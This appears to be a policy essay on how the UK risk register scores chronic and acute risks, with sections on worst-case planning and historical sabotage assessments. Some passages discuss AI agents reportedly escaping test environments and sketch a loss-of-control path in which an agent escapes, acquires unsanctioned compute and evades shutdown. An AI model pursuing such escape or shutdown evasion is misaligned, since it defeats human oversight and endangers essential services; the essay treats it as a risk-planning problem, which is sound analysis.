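The register scores only acute risks, meaning discrete emergencies, and the government counts AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. In the earlier classified edition, risk owners also scored chronic risks, describing each as an increase or decrease over a stated period and scoring that change. Chronic risks last appeared in the public register in 2020.

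The UK government now assesses chronic risks separately because probabilities suit them poorly. It makes no sense to ask how likely climate change is to "happen at least once" in five years. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 such risks. It draws on evidence about each risk and on workshops held to imagine how each might develop, and it maps which risks make others worse. It gives none of the risks a likelihood or impact score.

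The AI entry covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, lost jobs, cyberattacks and the possible use of the most advanced AI to design biological weapons. It leaves out loss of control. The closest it comes is a remark that AI might advance faster than safety measures. The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament.

AI also affects the register indirectly. Every owner of an acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, make that risk worse. If chatbots make it easier to produce a pathogen, that should raise the capability estimate in the entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. In July, the Cabinet Office announced new entries for cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and linked them to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI.

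This is a sensible arrangement for AI-assisted attacks, but the bands are too wide to show much of AI's effect. If AI doubled the two-year chance of a biological attack from 0.3% to 0.6%, the score would stay at 2, but if it doubled the chance from 0.7% to 1.4%, the score would rise to 3. Each of the middle bands spans a factor of five, so a doubling moves a risk to the next band only about 43% of the time (ln 2 ÷ ln 5), assuming the risk is equally likely to start anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale. An official who looked only at the scores could easily conclude that AI had made no difference.

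This arrangement does little to address loss of control, because it depends on an acute entry that AI can make worse. If an escaped AI system attacked the water supply, the entry for cyberattacks on water would describe the damage, but no risk owner would have had to estimate how likely the escape was.

In his February 2026 answer to the parliamentary question, Dan Jarvis added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to the exchange on Parallel Parliament. He gave no scores. The public document where officials compare pandemics with floods and power cuts doesn't include such a scenario.

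Nothing ministers have announced since has changed this. The July edition added seven risks, and loss of control was not among those the government named. The accompanying guide still classes AI as a chronic risk. In September, after the summer's escapes from test environments, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that AI could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security if it advanced faster than the means to control it. He also mentioned £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government response to incidents involving AI agents, but did not mention the register. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

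The chronic label fits some AI risks. If people gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, there is no single event to score. But an AI system that escapes and can't readily be stopped is as much a discrete emergency as a terrorist attack. The Cabinet Office seemed to agree in October, when it warned that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies that governments usually prepare for. AI could have both acute entries in the register and a chronic entry in the separate analysis, as terrorism and cyberattacks already do.

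### Scoring a loss of control

Suppose that officials gave loss of control an entry, with an illustrative best estimate of a 0.4% chance each year. Its score would depend on whether they classed the risk as malicious. If they did, the period would be two years and the chance 1 − 0.996², or 0.8%, which scores 2. If they filed it with accidents, the period would be five years and the chance 1 − 0.996⁵, or 2.0%, which scores 3, even though the AI systems would be just as dangerous.

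| Chance each year | Over two years (malicious) | Score | Over five years (accident) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.25% | 2 |
| 0.15% | 0.3% | 2 | 0.75% | 2 |
| 0.4% | 0.8% | 2 | 2.0% | 3 |
| 0.8% | 1.6% | 3 | 3.9% | 3 |
| 2% | 4.0% | 3 | 9.6% | 4 |

The label never moves a risk by more than one band, because the five-year chance is at most about two and a half times the two-year chance, while each band's upper limit is five times its lower limit. At the 1% boundary, the label changes the band when the yearly chance is between about 0.2% and 0.5%. Across the middle of the scale, it changes the band a little more than half the time.

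The government says it uses one scale for malicious and other risks so that people can compare them. The comparison works only if people account for the period each score covers, which is two years for malicious risks and five years for others. A malicious risk and an accident that each have a 4% chance over their periods both score 3, but the malicious risk has about a 2% chance each year and the accident about 0.8%.

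Loss of control is hard to classify as malicious or accidental, because an AI system can pursue a goal without malice. The method for malicious risks starts from an attacker's intent, which intelligence agencies are used to judging in people, for example by intercepting a terrorist group's messages or recruiting one of its members. Testers can measure what an AI system is able to do, and engineers can check how well its containment works, but they have much less evidence about what it would try to do. The method for accidents avoids the question of intent, but its data would come from systems that do not look for ways around a barrier.

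Whichever label the officials chose, they would still need a source for the 0.4%, and there are no past cases to count. In the British process, experts mostly challenge a number that a department has already produced. They add information, point out uncertain areas and help to correct inconsistent scores. In expert elicitation, the experts produce the number themselves. Typically, the organisers define the event and the period exactly, then ask each expert privately for a low, a best and a high estimate, with reasons. They show everyone the anonymous answers, let the experts argue, and ask again. Finally, they combine the answers, preferably by a rule fixed in advance.

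The rule for combining expert estimates can affect a score as much as the choice of experts. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of an event at 0.05%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.4%, which scores 2 as a malicious risk, judged over two years, and 3 as an accident, judged over five. The mean is 1.33%, pulled up by the 5% estimate. Using the mean gives about 2.6% over two years, which scores 3, and about 6% over five years, which scores 4. The same five estimates can therefore produce a score of 2, 3 or 4, depending on the combining rule and the time period, and few readers of the register would learn of either choice.

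Both rules are defensible. The average is the right answer if each expert is equally likely to be correct, and it gives weight to the most worried expert, which matters when a mistake could be catastrophic. The middle answer keeps one person's wild opinion from distorting the result. The choice is less awkward if organisers publish all five answers, and a minister would probably learn more from the spread between 0.05% and 5% than from either summary. Whether experts can make estimates like these accurately is a separate question.

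### What assessors do without data

UKHSA left disease X out of its 2026 assessment, although it used much the same method as the register. It bases likelihood on historical precedent, expert judgement, modelling and the protections that exist or may be developed, and it did not think this approach suited an entirely hypothetical threat. It also expected a real disease X to look much like one of the scenarios it had already written. The Cabinet Office did score disease X, treating it as the next member of a familiar family of diseases, whereas UKHSA scored only the known members of that family, one at a time.

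The United States has relied more openly on experts. In 2011 its Department of Homeland Security produced a Strategic National Risk Assessment, which covered 23 kinds of event, from hurricanes to a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon, but did not include AI. Officials used historical records and existing government models where they had them, and expert judgement to fill the gaps. They had no record of nuclear terrorism to consult, but still included it in the same assessment as floods. They published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the experts reached their figures.

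In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a global catastrophic risk assessment that Congress had required by law. It covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes. For asteroids and volcanoes, the researchers could draw on craters and geological deposits that record incidents going back millions of years. For AI, which has no such record, they described how it might lead to catastrophe, including by making nuclear war or a pandemic more likely.

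Each approach can go wrong. Borrowing a precedent works for disease X because pandemics resemble each other, but no past event resembles a large-scale loss of control closely enough to supply a rate. A description in words, like RAND's or the one in the British chronic analysis, reflects the lack of data, but ministers must then supply their own probability, and they may do so without noticing. An elicited number can look more certain than the opinions behind it. Leaving a threat out avoids these problems, but planners may assume it was judged negligible.

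A confidence rating partly answers the objection to scoring loss of control. UKHSA shows low confidence with an arrow that spans two bands on the grid. If officials gave loss of control a 3 and had low confidence in both directions, the arrows would cover the whole scale, from under 0.2% to over 25%. Even so wide a range would still show that officials had considered the threat and could neither estimate its likelihood precisely nor dismiss it. Scoring the threat would also give it an owner in the national system, who would have to write a scenario and defend it to other experts.

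The main problem is that people copy the scores without the arrows that show uncertainty, so a guess of 3 might draw money away from protection against floods, which damage British homes every winter. The government can reduce this problem by printing the range instead of a single score. This would take little work because the science department has already written loss-of-control scenarios for its own register.

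## Worst-case planning and its critics

Some critics of the reasonable worst case think that governments frighten themselves with bad scenarios and then waste money on them, while others think that British planners have left out the scenarios that matter most. Both groups can point to real failures, but they are often talking about different things, because people use "worst-case thinking" for three separate practices.

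### Three practices that share a name

British officials responsible for a risk plan for a bad but plausible case, called the reasonable worst-case scenario. The best argument for this is that nobody can build hospital beds or train engineers in the middle of an emergency, and a country that can handle a severe flood can usually handle a mild one.

It can be reasonable to act as if the worst case were certain, as fire brigades do every day. Most automatic alarms are false, but crews often set off anyway because a wasted journey does little harm and a late arrival can lead to deaths. This approach makes sense when the burden of responding is small compared with the possible loss and there is no time to find out more. It no longer makes sense once the crew arrives, because they can check for a fire before soaking the building.

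Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government can pay £1 billion for a barrier that would stop a flood, or go without and risk losing £10 billion. Maximin favours the barrier whether the chance of a flood is 50% or one in a million, because losing £10 billion is worse than paying £1 billion. Someone who wanted to minimise the average loss would build it only if the chance of a flood were above 10%.

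The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) mostly attacks worst-case thinking, but he accepts maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, where nobody can assign probabilities at all. The philosopher John Rawls had set two further conditions: the people choosing care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could have outcomes they could not accept. Someone asked to risk human extinction for slightly faster economic growth would seem to meet both. Sunstein's condition is harder to meet. Officials who know only that the yearly chance of a disaster is between 0.01% and 5% can still rule out 50%, and maximin doesn't use that information.

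### Probability neglect

Sunstein's main criticism is that when an outcome is frightening, people focus on how bad it would be and lose sight of how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect. In one experiment he cites, researchers asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance, roughly in line with the expected losses. For the same chances of a painful but safe electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10.

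Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, the average payment rose by 173% if he described the cancer plainly and by 81% if he described it in gruesome detail. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence about fear. It is better evidence that people handle small probabilities badly even when calm, since the students who read the plain description would pay less than three times as much to remove ten times the risk.

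Probability neglect also leads people to underreact. In another study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that their chance of dying on a car trip was 0.00000025, or one in four million, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips that chance adds up to 1%. Probability neglect is therefore a good reason to distrust people's reactions to a threat, but it doesn't show whether those reactions are too strong or too weak.

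People could take too little or too much precaution against threats with no incident record. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein observes that people protect themselves more readily when reminded of cases in which things went wrong. There has been no loss of control over AI to remind them of, but many films have depicted one.

### What counter-terrorism spending would have to prevent

Mueller and Stewart (2011) quantify this criticism in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*. By 2009 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of September 2001. Mueller and Stewart assumed, in the spending's favour, that it had cut the risk by 45 percentage points. To pay for itself, it would then have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, if an attack typically did $100 million of damage. If an attack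 typically did $1 billion of damage, it would have to prevent 167 a year.

Critics of worst-case planning fault officials for dwelling on consequences and neglecting likelihood. For some decisions, the Department of Homeland Security scored a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack together out of 80, scored the likelihood out of 20, and added the two. A target that nobody would attack could score 80 out of 100, whereas multiplying the two scores would have given it zero.

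But the result depends heavily on which attack they include in the calculation. They estimate that a nuclear explosion in central New York could cost $5 trillion. With that loss, the spending breaks even at one such attack every 30 years. It loses $53 billion a year if the yearly chance is 1%, and gains $38 billion if it is 5%. So whether the whole programme is worth its cost can depend on the likelihood of an attack that has never happened.

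Mueller and Stewart have a good answer to the argument that the threat of nuclear terrorism justified counterterrorism spending. Most of the money went on measures against small attacks by amateurs, which had little to do with stopping a nuclear one. Fear of a terrorist nuclear bomb is a strong reason to lock up enriched uranium, but not to buy airport body scanners.

### The one percent doctrine

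In November 2001, Vice-President Dick Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of ...". Risk Management Magazine's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012) treats the remark as a model of bad reasoning, but it is harder to dismiss than that.

By Mueller and Stewart's figure, a 1% chance of a nuclear explosion in New York is an expected loss of $50 billion, which justifies a very large response. The suspicion that al-Qaeda was getting help to build a bomb also had a basis, because two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in August 2001. Questioning them took little effort, and there might not have been much time. Up to that point, it was reasonable for Cheney to act before the threat was confirmed.

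Dick Cheney argued that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Treating a 1% chance as a certainty inflates the expected loss a hundredfold, which matters as soon as the response becomes expensive. Cheney's 1% was also only the chance that the scientists were helping, so the chance of an explosion must have been lower. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because of a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist.

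Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, uses Iraq to show that worst-case thinking can support either side of any question. If America did not invade, Saddam Hussein might use the weapons he might have, but invading might set off violence across the Middle East. A government that treats both outcomes as certain would conclude that it must invade and that it must not.

Schneier, a security technologist, also objects that worst-case thinking considers the dangers of an action but not its benefits, and that it requires proof the worst case is impossible, which nobody can supply. He adds that it rewards ignorance, since people who know less can imagine more dangers. He would make whoever proposes a change justify it. That works for a new airport rule, but it doesn't settle much about AI, because releasing a more capable model and passing a law against its release are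 both changes.

### The charge that registers plan too small

The sociologist Lee Clarke thinks that governments do too little worst-case thinking. In the University of Chicago Press's *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says airline passengers can reasonably keep in mind both that a crash is very unlikely and what would happen to them in one. His other example, life insurance, is weaker because insurers calculate premiums from death rates. Hurricane Katrina supports his view better. Engineers had known how to prevent the flooding of New Orleans, and social scientists had known how many people would stay behind, but officials behaved as though nobody could have imagined it.

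Clarke's later paper, *Possibilistic thinking*, proposes considering an event's consequences as well as its probability, so he is not defending Cheney.

British pandemic planning is the strongest evidence for his side. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024) gives the two scenarios in the 2019 risk assessment, an influenza pandemic with 820,000 deaths and an outbreak of any other new infectious disease with 200 deaths. Officials had based the second on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. The scientific committee behind it had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond a SARS-like outbreak, but the health department still used it as the only scenario for non-influenza diseases. By January 2023, COVID-19 had killed some 211,000 people in Britain, a peer told the House of Lords (2023).

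In 2019, a coronavirus pandemic was a speculative threat. SARS and MERS, a related disease, had caused smaller outbreaks, but a coronavirus pandemic had never happened. Officials estimated the yearly chance of a pandemic at 3% by counting the three in the twentieth century. All three were influenza, so relying on the incident record pointed officials towards influenza. The Inquiry concluded that another coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable, and that leaving it out was a fundamental error.

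Planning for the wrong virus was probably a less serious mistake than treating mass deaths as unavoidable. The influenza scenario was nearly four times as deadly as COVID-19 had been by January 2023, so officials had not underestimated how many people could die. But they planned to cope with the sick and the dead, and gave little thought to the testing, tracing and isolation that might have slowed the disease. The statistician Thomas House told the Science Media Centre that the popular summary, "we prepared for flu not COVID", made little sense to him, and another scientist quoted there thought the plans were as unfit for influenza as for other viruses.

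Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessment from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything. She said Britain relied on general capabilities that it could adapt quickly, and that her staff did not have the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. This is a fair defence of a short list, but it is less persuasive about this gap, because successive assessments had stated that a national plan for SARS existed. The Inquiry asked for the plan and was not satisfied that there had ever been one.

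### The catastrophes below the threshold

Boyd and Wilson (2023), two researchers in New Zealand, object more broadly that national risk assessments neglect global catastrophes. They found hardly any in the five countries' assessments they examined. Norway's assessment mentioned that a volcanic eruption could cool the earth by several degrees but left out the effects on the rest of the world. Yet they estimate that several risks of human extinction carry more expected deaths each year than all the usual natural hazards combined, even counting only people alive today.

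The classified assessment's threshold is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an event happening in the coming year. An event at that threshold that would kill all 69 million people in Britain would have an expected toll of 690 deaths a year, far more than floods cause.

Boyd and Wilson multiply likelihood by loss, as Mueller and Stewart do, but get the opposite result because they use much larger loss estimates. So people who call for proper risk assessment instead of worst-case thinking can't assume that it will justify dismissing the frightening scenarios.

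Very small probabilities are hard to trust, which is a difficulty for both sides. In an abstract that Schneier (2009) posted in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation is right. Suppose experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the true chance is 1%. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Officials also make mistakes with small numbers. In guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, they wrote the 1 in 100,000 threshold as "0.00001%", which is one in ten million.

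Multiplying probability by loss can also give very different disasters the same score. Mamuji and Etkin (2019), in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, compare a town that loses 1% of its assets every year with one that has a 1% yearly chance of losing everything. The expected losses are the same, but the first town can carry on indefinitely and the second may never recover. After surveying the plans of all 50 American states and 13 Canadian provinces and territories, along with nine national or regional registers, they concluded that emergency planners tend to underestimate risk because their methods often handle rare events badly.

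### What the British government changed

In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the first outside review of its method, from the Royal Academy of Engineering. The Inquiry reports that the engineers recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk. They also recommended giving more weight to impact and the country's preparedness, and no longer setting priorities mainly by likelihood, because officials can't assess it confidently for every risk. The Inquiry agreed.

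Giving likelihood less weight is good advice for emergency preparation but bad advice for restrictions. A department that follows it might stockpile some equipment it never uses. A minister who followed it when deciding what to ban would have no answer to Schneier's criticism, because an imagined worst case always has a high impact.

A House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in 2021. According to UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, the report called the UK's system for planning for risks deficient and too inflexible, and urged the government to prepare for events that Britain had never experienced. PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks* summarises its remedy as building general resilience instead of trying to forecast separate risks. General resilience is especially useful against threats that nobody has thought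 of, but it offers little against irreversible harm because it depends on being able to recover.

In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK Government agreed with the "spirit" of the report. It went further after the Inquiry, accepting in January 2025 that planning should not rest on a single scenario (UK Government, 2025). Departments must now consider several scenarios when they assess a risk's impact, and versions of a risk that need very different responses appear separately. Officials also analyse linked risks and update the classified assessment several times a year.

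The government kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for general capabilities that serve many emergencies, where the argument for using it is strongest. It promised that by 2026 it would pilot the engineers' approach, which is based on preparedness instead of likelihood. It offered less on prevention, mainly a promise to state each scenario's assumptions more clearly.

### The American rule on worst cases

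American federal agencies once had a legal duty to describe the worst case. The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, makes them study the environmental effects of major projects. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, wrote a rule for cases in which an agency lacked important information and could not reasonably get it. The agency had to analyse the worst case and say how likely it was. In 1983 a court applied the rule to a plan to bring supertankers into Galveston Bay in Texas, and told the government to consider a tanker losing its whole cargo.

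Environmental groups liked the rule. Sunstein thinks they were right to, given their aims, because a vivid worst case attracts attention even when it is very unlikely. The Reagan administration disliked the rule for much the same reason. In 1986 the Council replaced it with one that still required agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only where the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on pure conjecture.

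The change reached the Supreme Court through a dispute over a ski resort that the Forest Service wanted to allow in Washington State. The state's game department warned that the local mule deer herd might shrink by more than half. The Forest Service expected a much smaller loss and did not analyse the worst case. An appeals court ruled in 1987 that it had to, but in 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council. The justices held that the Act had never required a worst-case analysis, and they accepted the Council on Environmental Quality's view that the old rule distorted decisions by giving too much weight to highly speculative harms.

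Neither rule is in force today. The Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act, effective April 2025, and agencies now follow their own procedures. Congress amended the Act in 2023 to refer to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but no government-wide regulation sets out what agencies should do when evidence about a possible catastrophe is missing.

The 1986 test is still the better model for AI because it distinguished unlikely harms from poorly supported ones. Agencies had to discuss an improbable disaster if its mechanism was well supported, but could leave out a vivid one that had no evidence for it. It is hard, though, to decide what counts as credible evidence about a technology that changes every few months.

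### Writing a loss-of-control scenario

Suppose an official proposed this entry for the register: "An AI system escapes, copies itself across the internet and takes control of the country." Sunstein would object that it describes an outcome without giving its probability. Schneier could use the same scenario to argue against a ban, because if Britain banned the most capable models, a less careful country might build them first and lose control of them. Maximin would not help choose between a ban and doing nothing, since both would then have the same worst outcome.

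Leaving loss of control out of worst-case planning would repeat the mistake governments made with coronaviruses after SARS, because the AI agents' escapes in the summer of 2026 are much the same kind of precursor. But it was well known in 2019 that a new virus could cause a pandemic, whereas nobody has shown that an escape like these can grow into something people can't stop.

A better entry would begin with a causal path. For example, an AI agent gets out of its test environment and nobody notices for a day. It obtains computing power that its developer does not control. It then evades attempts to shut it down for weeks and disrupts essential services. Suppose, for illustration, that the first step has a 50% chance of happening within five years, the second follows in 20% of those cases, and the third follows in 30% of the cases that reach the second. The chance of the whole sequence is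 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%.

Anyone who finds this scenario far-fetched has to say which step would fail, and officials can look for evidence about that step. Setting out the steps also guards against the mistake that Mueller and Stewart found in counter-terrorism, because it shows which measures would interrupt them. Checks on who rents large amounts of computing power would interrupt the second step, but a ban on chatbots in schools would not interrupt any.

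Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing, but each extra step makes it less likely. A single scenario also leaves out every other route to the same disaster, so the total chance of that disaster is probably higher than 3%.

The entry would then need a range of scenarios, with a likelihood beside each.

| Scenario | Chance within five years (illustrative) | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
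| Agents reach outside organisations, and people stop them within days | Over 25%, since this has already happened | Incident reports and faster shutdown |
| Agents evade shutdown for weeks and disrupt essential services | 3% | Emergency plans, backup systems and prevention |
| Agents spread so widely that nobody can regain control | 0.1% | Prevention, because no emergency plan would work |

Officials who wrote only the middle scenario would prepare to cope with the damage, as they did with influenza, and might never ask how to prevent the last scenario. If they wrote only the last scenario, ministers might dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. The middle scenario would have a fair chance of meeting the American test of 1986, because real escapes support its first step. People would argue about whether the last scenario was conjecture.

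The likelihoods matter most for the last row. If permanently losing control of AI killed everyone in Britain, a 0.1% chance of it over five years would amount to about 14,000 expected deaths a year, more than eight times the number who die on the roads. If the true chance were a hundred times smaller, the figure would be about 140. Nobody can yet say which is closer, so officials would have to publish the range as well as the estimate.

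## How security agencies judged sabotage that had not happened

Security agencies have been estimating the likelihood of unprecedented events for decades. A government that waits for a saboteur to succeed may lose a power station or a fleet, so its analysts have to judge people who have not yet done anything. American agencies have done this soundly in some cases and disastrously in others, and historians can now read many of the files.

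### Capability, intent and access

An analyst with no past attacks to count usually assesses capability, intent and access. Capability is what a saboteur could do with the skills, people and equipment available. Intent is what the saboteur means to do, and access is whether the saboteur can reach something worth damaging. At a power station, for example, a retired turbine designer has the capability to wreck a turbine, a worker with a grudge may have the intent, and the night cleaner has the access. The risk is low unless one person has all three, or several people pool what they have.

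Evidence of a saboteur's capability, intent or access is a poor guide to the other two. Analysts judge capability from purchases, training and earlier operations. They judge intent from intercepted messages, informants and what the saboteur would gain. Access is usually the easiest to check, because the defender owns the target and can inspect it.

In *Countersabotage*, an article the CIA kept secret until 1993, Timm told counterintelligence officers to imagine themselves as the saboteur and to ask a plant's own staff how they would wreck it. He described an island factory whose managers took extreme precautions at the gates but left the two bridges to the island unguarded. He also warned that finding no sabotage equipment on a traveller does not clear him, because intelligence services taught their saboteurs to make it on the spot.

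If an attack requires intent, capability and access, its probability is the probability of intent, times the probability of capability given intent, times the probability of access given both. With illustrative figures of 20%, 50% and 10%, the result is 1%. The last two probabilities are conditional because a person who wants to wreck a turbine may study turbines and then apply for a job at the plant. An analyst who used the share of ordinary people with access to a turbine would get far too low a figure.

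Capability and intent also change at different speeds. A country needs years to build a nuclear weapon, but its leaders can change their minds quickly. Cautious planners therefore often work from capability alone, as American analysts did in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US Through 1957* (1953). This is a reasonable way to decide what to defend against, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is. France has been able to destroy London since the 1960s, yet Londoners don't expect a French attack.

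### Words for probability and confidence

In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the same sentence.

A 2015 directive now gives American intelligence analysts fixed ranges.

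| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

An American "unlikely" can be close to an even chance, which would surprise most readers. British analysts use the word for about 25–35%.

Analysts state their confidence as high, moderate or low. The directive forbids them to state it in the same sentence as a likelihood, so that readers don't confuse the two.

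### Hawaii, 1941

In 1941 General Walter Short commanded the US Army in Hawaii, where 37% of the population was of Japanese origin, according to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*. In January the navy secretary, Frank Knox, ranked the dangers by importance and probability, putting air bombing first, air torpedo attack second and sabotage last. The senior air officers in Hawaii also put an air attack first. There was a recent precedent at Taranto, where British carrier aircraft had crippled Italian battleships in harbour two months before Knox wrote.

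On 27 November Washington warned Short that hostile action was possible at any moment, and told him to carry out whatever reconnaissance he thought necessary without alarming civilians. Within an hour he ordered the alert that covered only sabotage. He reported this to Washington and nobody objected. The Army Pearl Harbor Board, whose findings are reproduced in ibiblio's *Critical Period*, noted that commanders in the Philippines, Panama and the western United States had received similar warnings and had all reported stronger measures.

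Short's men parked their planes wing to wing, which made them easier to guard but easier to bomb. On 7 December Japanese aircraft destroyed 149 American planes and killed or wounded more than 3,500 people, according to the National Park Service's *Executive Order 9066*. The FBI's senior agent in Hawaii later testified that nobody had committed sabotage during the raid.

Short told the board that a higher alert would have disrupted training and the delivery of aircraft to the Philippines, and that he had taken Washington's silence as agreement. He also conceded that a commander should prepare for the worst. ibiblio's *The Question of Sabotage*, a retrospective from about 1957, partly defends him. It recalls that people in Washington also thought sabotage was the main danger to American territory, partly because they remembered German agents blowing up the Black Tom munitions depot in New Jersey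 during the First World War.

Short guarded against sabotage, which people remembered happening on American soil, rather than an air raid on Hawaii, which had never happened. Planners had only reasoned that an air raid was possible, but they had better evidence for it than for sabotage. Short would have done better to ask only what Japan was able to do, since nobody doubted that it had aircraft carriers.

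### The West Coast, 1942

Ten weeks later General John DeWitt, who commanded the army on the West Coast, recommended removing everyone of Japanese ancestry from the area. He wrote that more than 112,000 "potential enemies" were at large there and showed signs of being organised. He added that the absence of any sabotage was "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken", as quoted in Digital History's *Personal Justice Denied*.

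The intelligence reports of the time were much calmer and assessed each element separately. Curtis Munson, a businessman who gathered information for the White House, reported in November 1941 that most Japanese Americans were loyal. Each naval district had 250 to 300 suspects, but intelligence officers privately considered only 50 or 60 of them dangerous. On access, he noted that Japanese Americans were mostly farmers, fishermen and shopkeepers with "no entree to plants or intricate machinery", and that guards would easily recognise them. Munson did expect some sabotage, mainly by agents sent from Japan, according to the National Archives' *Personal Justice Denied*, the report of a later federal commission.

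Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who had helped to break a Japanese spy ring, put the number of potential saboteurs and spies at about 3,500 nationwide, or 3% of ethnic Japanese residents, and thought the authorities could identify them individually. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, thought the calls for mass removal came from political pressure and that nobody had made a security case for it. But he doubted that American-born Japanese would stay loyal in an invasion, and his offices in San Diego and Seattle strongly favoured removal.

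At different times, DeWitt's command relied on the theory that ancestry decided loyalty and the theory that outsiders could not tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones, as the National Archives recounts. Neither theory required evidence about what any particular person intended.

DeWitt's argument from silence could have raised the probability of an organised network only slightly. Suppose he began by thinking there was a 10% chance of one. Suppose also, to be as generous to him as possible, that such a network would certainly have kept quiet for ten weeks, and that without one there was still a 10% chance that a lone fanatic would have acted. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11, which raises his 10% to 11%. If the network had only a 70% chance of holding all its members back, the silence lowers his estimate from 10% to 8%.

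Hawaii provided a much better test. The raid on 7 December gave any sabotage network there a favourable moment to act, and nobody did. If a network had a 30% chance of staying quiet during the raid, and quiet was 90% likely without one, then quiet was a third as likely with a network as without. That would reduce a 10% suspicion that a network existed to under 4%. Munson made the same point when he wrote that "an attack is the proof of the pudding". DeWitt's best reply would have been that saboteurs were waiting for a full invasion, but he would then have needed evidence that Japan could mount one.

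The authorities already had a narrower measure than mass removal. The FBI had drawn up lists of suspect foreign nationals before the war, and by mid-February the Justice Department held 2,192 Japanese, 1,393 Germans and 264 Italians. According to an army history on ibiblio, DeWitt himself had opposed mass internment in December, saying that "an American citizen, after all, is an American citizen". *Ochikubo v. Bonesteel* (1945), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, recounts that Attorney General Francis Biddle declined to order the mass removal and told DeWitt that any such removal would be a matter of military necessity for the War Department.

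President Roosevelt signed the order on 19 February 1942, and the army forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. At first it let them move inland on their own, to states with many dams, power lines and war industries. According to the National Archives, the federal commission thought this raised strong doubts about how seriously the War Department took the threat.

In 1948 Congress acknowledged that there was no record of sabotage or espionage by the Japanese Americans removed from the West Coast. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people in guarded camps had little opportunity for either. Hawaii is a better comparison, because the authorities there detained only a small fraction of a larger Japanese American population. It had no recorded sabotage by Japanese Americans either. In the 1980s a federal commission concluded that military necessity had not justified the removal,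 and blamed racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. In 1988 Congress apologised and granted $20,000 to each survivor.

### Nuclear weapons smuggled into the United States

In 1951, two years after the first Soviet nuclear test, American intelligence agencies considered whether the Soviet Union might smuggle a bomb into the country before a war. They examined capability and access. *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009) lists the routes they considered, including merchant ships, disguised aircraft and diplomatic baggage. According to *Like the commies before them* in Maclean's, they also considered agents who would bring in parts and assemble them with the help of American sympathisers.

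By 1960 the analysts had more to say about whether the Soviet Union would smuggle in a weapon. They accepted that it could but called an attempt "most unlikely" except as part of a deliberate general war. The CIA's *The Clandestine Introduction of Weapons of Mass Destruction into the US* (1968) gave reasons. The Soviet Union already had missiles, so a hidden bomb would add little to an attack, and its discovery might provoke an American first strike. China had more to gain because it had no other way to hit the United States with a nuclear weapon, but the analysts still thought an attempt unlikely, given how the Americans would respond if they found the bomb.

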